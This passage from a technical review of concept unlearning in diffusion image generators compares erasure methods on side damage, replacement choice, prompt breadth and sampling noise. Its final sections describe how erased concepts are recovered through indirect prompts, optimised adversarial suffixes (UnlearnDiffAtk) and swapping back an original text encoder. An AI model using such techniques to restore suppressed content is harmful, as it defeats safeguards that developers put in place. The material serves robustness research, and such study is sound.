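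No method averaged both more than 90% unlearning accuracy and more than 80% neighbour preservation. TRuST came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%. UCE preserved the most, at 88.6%, but its unlearning accuracy was only 80.6%. STEREO preserved the least, at 18.0% on average, although its unlearning accuracy was at least 93% on every target. It searches for artificial word embeddings that bring the target back, then trains the model to suppress everything along their directions. The damage fell mainly on neighbours, as preservation of the unrelated controls stayed above 85% for twelve of the thirteen methods.

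The table gives neighbour preservation for the four methods tested on all ten targets. EraseDiff alternates between forgetting and retention objectives.

| Target | κ | ESD | EraseDiff | SalUn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 83.0% | 87.4% | 67.6% | 32.0% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 81.3% | 81.2% | 72.4% | 25.1% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 67.5% | 23.2% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 82.4% | 75.1% | 62.7% | 26.6% |
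| Butterfly | 0.66 | 78.1% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 87.4% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 81.1% | 76.5% | 39.4% | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 58.0% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 13.8% |
| Car | 0.83 | 73.8% | 78.7% | 66.8% | 16.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 93.5% | 80.3% | 58.0% | 1.8% |

On the original five targets, STEREO's preservation falls steadily as κ rises, from 31.96% for castle to 1.81% for dog. Preservation falls in the same order for AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, from 83.1% to 63.1%. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and preservation is −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EraseDiff and −0.15 for ESD. Only STEREO's correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a value beyond about ±0.65 with ten targets.

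STEREO also provides the fairest test of overlap, because it removed every target almost completely. ESD's unlearning accuracy was 98% for snakes but only 75% for dogs and 40% for trees, so it probably preserved the neighbours of dog and tree partly because it removed those targets less completely. This incomplete removal could hide a real effect of overlap.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that, on the five added targets, preservation averaged over the four methods falls in exact order of κ. However, it falls only from 65.0% for snake to 58.8% for car, and fish, tree and butterfly are within a point of each other. The choice of method matters far more. For castle alone, preservation ranges from 32.0% with STEREO to 98.2% with SEOT, which changes the prompt's embedding at generation time.

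In the reported per-target results, only three combinations of method and target had both more than 90% unlearning accuracy and more than 80% neighbour preservation: SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Castle and snake are the two targets with the lowest κ, which can be estimated before unlearning.

### Disturbed activations and damaged pictures

Wang and colleagues tested the bound in its own units by measuring how far unlearning moved the neighbours' activations. With STEREO, the distance was 75.9 for castle's neighbours and 257.0 for dog's, which is 3.4 times as large, while κ was 3.3 times as large. The value of $L$ implied by each target was nearly constant, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, as expected for a method operating at the bound.

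The match is less impressive than it looks, because κ was measured in the middle of the network and the distances were measured in a later layer. In the later layer, κ is similar for castle (0.39) and cat (0.36), yet STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's. If both κ and the distances are taken from that layer, the implied $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

The distances also correspond poorly to visible damage. ESD moved the neighbours of dog furthest, but preserved 93.5% of them, its best result. SalUn moved the neighbours of all four original animals by similar distances, between 215 and 221, but its preservation ranged from 39.4% for horse to 73.0% for cat.

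SalUn's scores on the five added targets need particular caution. After SalUn removed butterflies, CLIP recognised only 0.9% of all neighbour and control images, compared with 36.0% before. Yet the paper reports that 93.9% of control performance survived. Controls make up almost a quarter of those images, so both figures can be right only if CLIP had recognised almost none of the original model's control images.

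### Relabelling when the data are entangled

SalUn did unusually badly on horse. It preserved 39.4% of the neighbours at 95% unlearning accuracy, while ESD preserved 81.1% at 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SalUn's mask moves activations more than removal requires, but they measured about the same movement in the neighbours for SalUn (216) and ESD (214). SalUn's relabelling may be a better explanation, and an earlier study of image classifiers shows how it could cause the damage.

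Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix inside a classifier. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of image $i$ just before the final layer, $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ the average features of the forget and retain sets, and $\mu$ the average over all images. Their entanglement score is

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\text{mean}_{r}\|\phi_i-\mu_r\|^2+\text{mean}_{f}\|\phi_i-\mu_f\|^2}{\tfrac12\big(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\big)}$$

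The entanglement score is high when the forget and retain sets are both widely spread but have nearly the same average. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-10, their scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They judged each method by how closely its accuracy matched a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test images. The measure subtracts each accuracy gap from 1 and multiplies the results, so gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points give $0.90\times0.95\times0.95=0.81$, where 1 is a perfect match.

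Every method did worse when entanglement was high than when it was low, and SalUn and plain random relabelling did very poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when two images have similar features, training the model to mislabel the forgotten one also pushes the retained one towards the wrong label. In a generator, training "horse" to behave like another prompt could change "donkey" in the same way. The evidence for generators is indirect because these forget sets mixed images from many classes rather than representing a single concept.

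Zhao and colleagues also tested memorisation. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability if it is left out. A typical photo of a truck scores near zero because the model can learn to classify it from other truck photos, while a mislabelled photo scores high. Most methods were better at unlearning less memorised images. Even leaving the model unchanged worked well for these, since a model retrained without them would still recognise them.

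SalUn and random relabelling, by contrast, did better on highly memorised images than on typical ones, where they pushed accuracy below that of the retrained model. SalUn's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.73 to 0.89 when a mixed forget set was split by memorisation and the parts were unlearned one after another, starting with the least memorised.

Entanglement and memorisation are different factors, but the experiment did not fully separate them. On CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set and 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. Memorisation may therefore explain some of the difficulty other methods had. It probably does not explain SalUn's failure, because SalUn did better on memorised images.

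Low memorisation scores for individual images don't make a whole concept easy to remove. Each score measures the effect of leaving out one image, such as a photo of a truck, while the other truck photos stay in the training set. Removing the concept "truck" takes out all of those photos, and a model retrained without them could no longer learn what a truck is.

### Neighbours that are examples of the target

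Removal should cause some of the damage in Wang and colleagues' results. The five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. A model retrained without any pictures of dogs couldn't generate a labrador, so preserving only 1.8% of these neighbours may be close to ideal.

This also makes the relationship with κ harder to interpret. Four of bear's five neighbours are bears, four of horse's seven are horses, and one of cat's five, the kitten, is a cat. Castle's neighbours are mostly other kinds of building. The five targets fall in the same order whether ranked by κ or by the share of neighbours that are examples of the target, so STEREO's steady decline could reflect either κ or that share.

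Results for the five added targets suggest that overlap does not fully explain the differences. All seven of snake's neighbours are snakes, yet its κ is only 0.37 and STEREO preserved 25.1% of them, far more than it preserved of dog's neighbours. Even so, a fair test of damage needs neighbours that unlearning should preserve.

Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provide one by removing a single breed, the German Shepherd. They used a generator that makes an image in four steps. Such a model should predict nearly the same finished image from two adjacent noise levels, and the squared difference between the two predictions is its consistency error $e$. To remove an object, their method, CePU, minimises

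$$-\log\sigma\big(b\,[e_\theta-e_{\theta^*}]\big)$$

on pictures of the target. Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen original weights, $b$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Like gradient reversal, this raises the model's error on the target, but the push fades once the error is well above the original. A second term keeps the predictions for retained images close to the original model's.

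The table shows how often a classifier recognised each breed. FADE is an earlier method designed to protect neighbouring concepts.

| Breed | Original model | FADE | CePU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Shepherd (target) | 98.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Malinois | 35.2% | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Rottweiler | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Norwegian Elkhound | 61.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Labrador Retriever | 98.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
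| Golden Retriever | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of the other five | 79.0% | 75.3% | 77.8% |

The Malinois, which looks much like a German Shepherd, is the hardest case. FADE reduced the number of recognisable Malinois images by more than a third, but CePU barely reduced it, so similar appearance doesn't make visible damage inevitable.

However, Patel and colleagues had included the other breeds in the retain set. The result shows that training can protect neighbours that the developer lists, but not what happens to breeds left off the list. The test also used a single plain prompt template, whereas the bound requires removal to hold for every prompt, so the two results don't conflict.

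### Overlap across categories and models

The degree of overlap does not clearly separate vehicles, animals and everyday items. Car, the only vehicle among the ten targets, has a κ of 0.83, between the values for bear and dog. The seven animals range from 0.37 to 0.89. None of the ten is an everyday item, but Wang and colleagues estimated κ for sunglasses, which they did not unlearn, and got 0.99, higher than for any of the animals.

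Animals with many named subtypes may still have an advantage in the scoring. Mares, ponies and stallions each cover 66% to 78% of the horse samples, while donkeys, the closest animal that isn't a horse, cover 41%. With only donkeys, zebras and mules as neighbours, horse's κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81. But car's neighbours are also mostly subtypes, such as sedan and hatchback, and snake's low score shows that subtypes alone don't produce a high κ.

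The values also change from one generator to another. In SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, castle's κ is 0.72, between cat's 0.65 and dog's 0.92. ESD's neighbour preservation fell in this new order, from 90.9% for cat to 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. This supports κ as a measure specific to each model, although three targets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

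FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator, fits this explanation less well. Its text encoder, T5, showed no measurable overlap for any of the five original targets. Inside the image-generating network, the overlap estimate was close to 1 even for airplane and teapot, so it couldn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Yet ESD cut neighbour preservation to 35.6% for dog, 37.8% for cat and 40.5% for castle, while the controls stayed above 95%. Unlearning can evidently damage neighbouring concepts even without measurable overlap in the text encoder.

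Overlap also does not explain the clearest category difference in earlier results, in which ESD-x left every CIFAR-10 vehicle more recognisable than any animal. Car's κ is almost the same as horse's and lower than dog's. Wang and colleagues did not estimate κ for Imagenette, which has few classes that resemble each other. Testing whether overlap makes chain saws more harmful to remove than parachutes would require κ for both classes and pictures of tools and aircraft from outside the dataset.

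## Causes that lie in the procedure

An experimenter removing "truck" and "bird" from the same generator has to decide what the model should generate instead, which words stand for the target, which random starts to train on, and how long to train. Each of these decisions can make one concept look harder to remove than another.

### Near and far replacements

Mandal and Gottwald tried a near and a far replacement with the same method. They removed golden retrievers from their diffusion transformer, first with labrador retrievers as the replacement and then with mopeds. Write $L(x',c)$ for the diffusion loss on pictures $x'$ of the replacement with the golden retriever label $c$, and $L(x',c')$ for the loss on the same pictures with their own label. The replacement loss is

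$$L^{R}=L(x',c)+L(x',c')$$

The first term trains the model to draw a labrador when given the label "golden retriever". The second preserves the model's ability to draw a labrador when given the label "labrador". SalUn's relabelling instead trains on noisy pictures of the target.

When labradors were the replacement, UNO cut the share of golden retrievers to 18% in 6.4 seconds, or three to four steps. FID was 11.8, compared with 12.7 for the original model. Sample pictures show that replacing golden retrievers with mopeds also worked, even when one of the two classes had only 13 training pictures instead of 1,300. There is no FID or time for mopeds, and both runs trained on only two classes. The test therefore shows that a distant replacement is possible, but not how it affects the other classes.

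The score may also favour mopeds as a replacement. Mandal and Gottwald stopped at 18% because their classifier is right only about 82% of the time. A classifier can easily mistake a labrador for a golden retriever but is unlikely to mistake a moped for one, so the same degree of removal can look less complete when the replacement resembles the original.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing one concept harms a model's ability to generate others. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings, and equipment) and removed one class from each group, using seven replacements: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader term, two unrelated concepts, and the empty prompt. After each removal, they generated 500 images per class and checked whether a classifier's top five predictions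 included the right label.

The pattern was the same in all five groups. Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also removed the least of the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among replacements that did remove the target, a closely related concept, such as a moving van or school bus for the garbage truck, preserved other concepts best. Two classes, bell cote and oboe, were damaged regardless of which concept Bui and colleagues removed or which replacement they used. The original model drew both recognisably only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned classes can show damage that has little to do with the target.

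Bui and colleagues then automated the choice. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights, their method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{c'}\;\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(c')\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(c')-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(c')\big\|^2$$

The search is for a replacement $c'$ that makes both terms large. The first term is small for synonyms of the target, which rules them out. The second is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, which are mostly close neighbours. Training then lowers both terms, so the model learns to draw the neighbour for the target prompt while keeping the neighbour itself intact.

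Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, ran a similar test on ten concepts with five types of replacement and kept every other setting fixed. Replacements that overlapped with the target left the most of it behind. Unrelated ones removed more but did the most damage, both to neighbours and to a broad pool of other concepts. To combine the two outcomes, they scored each replacement by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)(1-D)$$

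where $S$ is the strength of removal, $\tau$ the strength that counts as sufficient, and $D$ the damage. With $\tau=0.8$, a replacement with $S=0.9$ and $D=0.3$ scores 0.70, while a gentler one with $S=0.4$ and $D=0.1$ scores 0.45. The best average went to concepts of the same general kind as the target that lack its defining features. Two other papers describe the same balance. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the best substitute is close in meaning to the target but not associated with it. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that a distant substitute needs large weight changes, while a close one can drift back into the target.

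A seemingly neutral rule can therefore favour one category. If an experimenter picks each CIFAR-10 replacement at random from the other nine classes, an animal is replaced by another animal five times in nine, but a vehicle is replaced by another vehicle only three times in nine. On average, animals would have nearer replacements, which could make them look harder to remove and make their removal look less harmful to the other classes. In Imagenette, the garbage truck would always get a distant replacement, unless parachute counts as a vehicle.

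### Staying close to the original output

Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, argue that the best target for training may not be another concept at all. For a replacement prompt $c'$, the distance that training has to cover is

$$d=\big\|\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c')\big\|$$

They cite earlier work showing that models keep less of their general ability when this starting distance is larger. They therefore look for an output much closer to the original than any named replacement, but far enough away that a classifier no longer recognises the target.

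To isolate the target concept, Zhao and colleagues take the difference between the model's predictions with the target prompt and with an empty one, and train a small network to split it into four parts. The parts differ in whether they change with the image noise and whether they change with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues assume that the part that changes with the prompt but not with the noise carries the concept. They push only that part away from its original value, and stop when it has moved by 3% of the length of the whole difference.

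| Average over Imagenette | Target still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4% | 87.8% |
| Concept Ablation, which uses a fixed replacement | 7.2% | 82.9% |
| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| UCE | 1.9% | 76.8% |

CoreUnlearn preserved the other classes best, but the methods differ in much more than the distance to their training target. The finished images also fit the argument poorly, because target images changed more under CoreUnlearn than under any method it was compared with (0.462 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look). Evidently, a small change in part of the predicted noise can grow into a large change in the image over many denoising steps.

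### Broad names and single keywords

The name of the target also affects the result. "Mammal" covers poodles, whales and thousands of other animals, but an edit tied to that word may not affect a prompt that says "poodle". *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou et al., 2026) shows this happening after "mammal" is removed. It also reports results on SEE, a benchmark that measures how often a target reappears when the prompt uses a more specific or related name.

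The table gives those rates for seven of the benchmark's eleven categories. The second column of figures gives the average for six methods that change the model's weights, including ESD and UCE. Semantic Surgery subtracts the target's direction from the encoded prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Category | Original model | Six weight-editing methods | Semantic Surgery | Dai and colleagues |
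|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 93.9% | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 92.7% | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 92.8% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Food | 94.3% | 89.9% | 25.3% | 4.4% |
| Electronics | 86.0% | 80.0% | 35.2% | 2.3% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 63.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 60.7% | 31.5% | 25.5% |

The weight-editing methods barely reduced recognition of specific vehicles and animals, but cut it by 25 to 31 points for kitchen and indoor items. Names may explain the difference. Dai and colleagues note that kitchen and indoor items have many compound names, so an edit to "cup" can also reach a prompt for a "coffee cup". A prompt for a "poodle" doesn't contain the word "mammal", so an edit to "mammal" may not reach it.

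Dai and colleagues extended Semantic Surgery to look up each term in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, and mark "poodle", for example, as a mammal. The method then subtracts a weighted direction for every marked term from the encoded prompt. Another rule stops "bat" in "baseball bat" from counting as an animal. The WordNet lookup alone cut the average rate across all eleven categories from 29.5% to 12.2%, with the same model and edit strength, so the failure was mostly in matching the name to the prompt. A second addition, which keeps adjectives attached to the right nouns, brought the rate to 10.0%.

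If a model can still generate a poodle after "dog" is removed, SEE counts that as a failure. Wang and colleagues instead counted puppies and labradors as neighbours of "dog" and gave credit for preserving them. A method that reacts only to the exact word would therefore do badly on SEE and well on their measure.

Broad names also make the choice of replacement more important. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 artist styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, each with seven groups of replacements. For each concept, they copied one cross-attention layer at a time from the unlearned model into the original and measured how much the target faded. If $p_i$ is layer $i$'s share of the total effect and $N$ the number of layers, the spread of the effect is

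$$\frac{1}{N}\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

The spread is 1 if all $N$ layers contribute equally and $1/N$ if only one contributes. For concepts with a wider spread, unlearning tended to leave more of the target behind and to fail with more of the replacements. "Dog" had a wider spread than "corgi" and gave less consistent results. CIFAR-10 has broad class names such as "dog" and "truck", while Imagenette has narrow ones such as "English springer" and "garbage truck", so a comparison across the two datasets also changes how broad the target is.

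A narrow target can still have many descriptions. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give the example of a banana, which a user can also request as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. They argue that a single keyword represents one point in a concept's range of meaning, so training on it misses other descriptions and can still damage related concepts. Their remedy puts the target and its replacement into the same varied contexts $k$, such as "waving" for a person:

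$$\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(k+c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(k+c')\big\|^2$$

Because the context appears on both sides, training does not push the model to forget waving. The change improved celebrity removal by about half on a GPT-assigned score. Simply adding contexts to methods that edit attention weights directly backfired, because those methods then suppressed the contexts too. For these methods, Pham and colleagues instead blend the target's encoded words with the contexts.

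The choice of alternative names can also distort a test. The synonyms that Polowczyk and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 included "vehicle" for automobile, though it is a broader category, and "tadpole" for frog, though the two look quite different. A low score on such words may be weak evidence about whether the concept was removed.

### The starting noise

Two images from the same prompt differ because the sampler starts from different random noise. After unlearning, the target concept may disappear for most noise samples but still appear for others. Komaei Koma and colleagues call this probabilistic forgetting. They measured it with 200 nudity prompts, first using one fixed starting noise per prompt and then 20 different ones. For prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed noise, nudity reappeared in 1% of the new images with SalUn, 7% with ESD, 25% with UCE and 55% with Forget-Me-Not.

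A single random start can give a misleading result for one prompt, but it doesn't necessarily bias an average over many prompts. ESD's overall failure rate was 14.0% with one start and 12.75% with twenty. Most object tests use one prompt and a few hundred starts, so their results still have sampling error. If the true rate is 5%, a test with 200 images will usually measure between 2% and 8%. Differences of two or three percentage points between classes could therefore often be due to sampling error.

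Starting noise matters during training too. Many methods generate their own forget set as they go, and a start that no longer produces the target teaches the model little about removing it. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore use adaptive sampling, the change they made to Receler, which scores 20 starts with a classifier and trains on the top four. If $A_i$ is the score for start $i$, from 0 to 1, and $\bar A$ the average over the batch, that start's weight in the unlearning loss is

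$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A+\gamma}$$

The constant $\gamma=0.0001$ prevents division by zero once the target has almost disappeared. Suppose four starts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other sixteen score zero. The average is 0.1, so the four weights are about 9, 6, 3 and 2.

The next table compares ordinary and adaptive sampling on Imagenette. The last column, calculated from the class results, shows how strongly damage to other classes under ordinary sampling correlates with damage under adaptive sampling across the ten targets, after correcting for the original model's accuracy.

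| Method | Target still recognised | Other classes recognised | Correlation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.2% → 1.0% | 70.7% → 71.5% | 0.78 |
| Receler | 0.1% → 0.7% | 72.5% → 79.9% | 0.02 |
| ACE | 1.0% → 1.3% | 78.6% → 79.1% | 0.68 |
| EAP | 0.0% → 1.1% | 75.6% → 76.8% | 0.79 |

Adaptive sampling mainly reduced damage to the other classes, by a large amount for Receler and a small amount for the other three methods. For Receler, it also completely changed the order of which targets were most harmful to remove, with parachute moving from second least harmful to second most. The order stayed mostly the same for the other methods. Under adaptive sampling, removing chain saw did the most damage with every method except ACE, where it came second to French horn. This suggests that the cause is something about chain saws, or about the nine classes left to score, rather than the choice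 of starts.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer wasted updates. However, adaptive sampling also took far fewer training steps, which alone could protect other classes. Receler's largest gain was on French horn, which the original model drew correctly from almost every start, so informative starts were plentiful, at least at first. The gains also depend on the classifier that guides the sampling. With a smaller one, MobileNetV2, recognition of the other classes fell slightly for ESD, ACE and EAP, and all four methods removed the target less completely.

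### Settings tuned for each class

Training every concept for the same number of steps can make results differ, because concepts can respond to training at different speeds. Suppose each step removes 5% of what is left of one concept but only 1% of what is left of another. After 80 steps, 1.7% of the first remains and 45% of the second, so the second looks hard to remove. After 400 steps, only 1.8% of the second remains, but the first has been trained for 320 more steps than necessary. Those extra steps can damage other concepts, especially with gradient reversal, which can make removing the first look unusually damaging.

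Polowczyk and colleagues avoided a single fixed setting by choosing one for each CIFAR-10 class. Steps multiplied by learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move the model:

| Target | Replacement | Steps | Learning rate | Steps × rate | Still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | sea | 150 | 0.00003 | 0.0045 | 1.8% |
| Deer | sea | 150 | 0.00003 | 0.0045 | 2.3% |
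| Airplane | street | 200 | 0.00002 | 0.0040 | 2.7% |
| Cat | forest | 150 | 0.00003 | 0.0045 | 3.0% |
| Ship | ground | 180 | 0.00003 | 0.0054 | 3.6% |
| Horse | forest | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0030 | 5.3% |
| Frog | sky | 200 | 0.00003 | 0.0060 | 7.7% |
| Truck | sky | 80 | 0.00003 | 0.0024 | 10.8% |
| Dog | forest | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 | 12.2% |
| Bird | sand | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.0040 | 16.0% |

Dog and truck had the least training by this measure, and they are among the three classes that UnGuide removed least completely. Longer training might have removed them as completely as the others, so their scores don't show that they are harder to remove. Bird is more likely to be a difficult class, because it had as much training as airplane and still scored much worse. Automobile and deer, a vehicle and an animal, are the only pair with identical settings and the same replacement, and their scores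 differ by half a point.

Tuning each class separately can also hide a real difference in how hard classes are to remove. If an experimenter trains every class until 3% of its images are recognisable, every class will score 3%. The difference will then appear in the number of steps and the damage to other classes, which a table of removal scores leaves out.

### A design that would separate the causes

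A fair comparison would use the same learning rate for every class and save the model at the same points, for example after 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps. The experimenter would then pick, for each class, the first saved model that produces the target in at most 5% of images. The number of steps it took measures how hard the target is to remove, and the loss of accuracy on other concepts at that point measures the damage. This avoids the distortion caused by stopping every class at the same step, and it keeps differences between classes from being hidden by tuning each one separately.

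The classes should start from similar accuracy in the original model, because subtracting the starting score is only a rough correction. Requiring at least 90% accuracy would leave only four Imagenette classes (English springer, French horn, golf ball and parachute). The class names should also be about equally broad, and the experimenter should decide in advance whether subtypes count as the target.

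Every class would need the same set of replacements: a close relative that isn't a synonym, an unrelated object and the empty prompt. To check that "close" means the same for trucks as for dogs, the experimenter could measure the distance $d$ between the original model's predictions for each class's prompt and for its replacement. Each combination of class and replacement would need several training runs with different random seeds, and several hundred images generated from starting noise that training didn't use.

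More seeds cannot make up for too few classes. If results vary between classes with standard deviation $s_c$ and between runs on the same class with standard deviation $s_r$, the standard error of a category's average over $n$ classes with $m$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_c^2}{n}+\frac{s_r^2}{nm}}$$

Additional runs shrink only the second term. Forget-Me-Not's results for everyday items had a spread of 17 points. With that spread, an average over two animals would have a standard error of at least 12 points, even with unlimited seeds. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably requires 44 classes, and with that many the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

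Testing three categories of 44 classes, with three replacements per class and three training seeds per replacement, would take 1,188 runs. SalUn took 667 seconds to remove an object on UnlearnCanvas. At that rate, training would take about 220 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to generate and score the images. Finding 44 suitable vehicle classes might be harder than paying for the computation.

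If vehicles needed more steps than animals with all three replacements, the cause would probably be the concepts themselves or how the model represents them. Estimating κ for each class before training could then test whether overlap explains the difference. If the category that needed more steps changed with the replacement, neither category would be harder in general.

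## Whether a removed concept comes back

Experimenters measure unlearning accuracy with prompts that name the target, and most methods train on the same name. A model can therefore score close to 100% only because the words "garbage truck" no longer produce one. The weights that generate garbage trucks may still work, just as a classifier can stop predicting a class while its internal features still separate that class from the others. If so, garbage trucks can reappear when a prompt hints at one, when an attacker finds wording that still works, or when someone trains the model further.

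*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses two tests that bypass the prompt, either giving the edited model an unfinished image from the original model to complete or adding noise partway through generation. A classifier still recognised the removed objects and styles in 42.7% of images for UCE and 21% to 37% for versions of ESD. For the paper's own method, HiRM-S, the rates were 9.4% and 7.0% in the two tests. Unfinished images already contain much of the target's outline, so even a model retrained without the target might complete some of them.

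### Prompts that never name the target

An indirect prompt describes the target's usual setting without naming the target. Wang and colleagues built these prompts from words that often accompany each target in web captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for horse, or "moat" and "drawbridge" for castle. They generated 100 to 235 images per target, and the table gives the share that CLIP labelled as the target.

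| Target | Original model | ESD | EraseDiff | SalUn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 9.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Snake | 6.0% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fish | 11.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tree | 61.8% | 48.0% | 55.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Butterfly | 12.2% | 28.9% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 96.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| Horse | 75.5% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 28.5% | 7.5% |
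| Bear | 85.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Car | 60.0% | 28.6% | 49.3% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| Dog | 27.0% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |

After ESD, indirect prompts still produced a castle 6.5% of the time, about two thirds of the 9.5% rate before unlearning. For horse, 44% of the original rate remained after ESD and 38% after SalUn. For bear, the figures were 11% and 6%. Horse and bear have almost the same entanglement coefficient (0.81 and 0.82), so overlap with other concepts doesn't explain the difference. A stronger link between horses and their settings doesn't explain it either, because the original model produced bears from indirect prompts more often than horses.

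Testing only with prompts that named a horse would have understated how often the concept came back. After SalUn, 5% of the images from those prompts showed a horse, compared with 28.5% from indirect prompts. For AdvUnlearn, the figures were 2.5% and 23%. The true recovery rates could be higher, since CLIP's list of labels includes "mare" and "stallion", and an image with either label doesn't count as a horse.

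SalUn's zeros for snake, fish, tree and butterfly may reflect general damage to the model rather than complete removal, since its scores for other concepts, if they are right, also fell sharply. The butterfly results for ESD and EraseDiff are odd, because removal should not make butterflies more common. CLIP may have labelled distorted flowers as butterflies because no other label fit better.

An average over targets can hide a failure on one of them. For the five original targets (castle, cat, horse, bear and dog), UCE's average recovery rate was 10.5%, slightly better than SalUn's 12.8%. But UCE's standard deviation across targets was 23.4 points, about the largest possible with that average, so one target must have come back in roughly half of its images and the other four almost never.

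### Adversarial prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote their prompts without looking for weaknesses in the edited model, whereas an attacker can search for wording that brings the concept back. The standard evidence on objects comes from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn. They used 50 prompts per object, all of which had produced the object in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their main attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, adds a short optimised string to the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the target appears.

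| | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench | Church | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.7 |
| SalUn | 42% | 74% | 14% | 62% | 17.4–18.9 |
| EraseDiff | 38% | 82% | 16% | 52% | 17.1–19.2 |
| ESD | 26% | 58% | 48% | 60% | 18.1–24.8 |
| ScissorHands | 2% | 24% | 8% | 6% | 55.2–68.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 14% | 4% | 6% | 17.3–18.1 |

SalUn scored at least 99.6% on all four objects in Fan and colleagues' plain-prompt test, but the concepts differed greatly in how easily they could return. The gap between parachute and garbage truck is more than three times its standard error, even with only 50 prompts per object, so it is unlikely to be chance.

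Parachute had the highest attack success rate for every edited model except ESD's, where church was two points higher. How well the original model drew each object doesn't explain why these two are harder to remove, because in the earlier Imagenette figures its parachutes were the most recognisable of the four objects and its churches the least. The order of the other two depends on the method. Tench was easier to recover than garbage truck after ESD but harder after SalUn.

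At each training step, AdvUnlearn searches for a disguised prompt $c^*$ that still brings the target back, then minimises

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\tilde c)\big\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\tilde c$ for one of 243 prompts about other things. The first term applies ESD's loss to the disguised prompt, and the second keeps the model's other predictions close to the original's. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the U-Net can still draw the target, and anyone with the original text encoder could restore the concept by swapping it back in.

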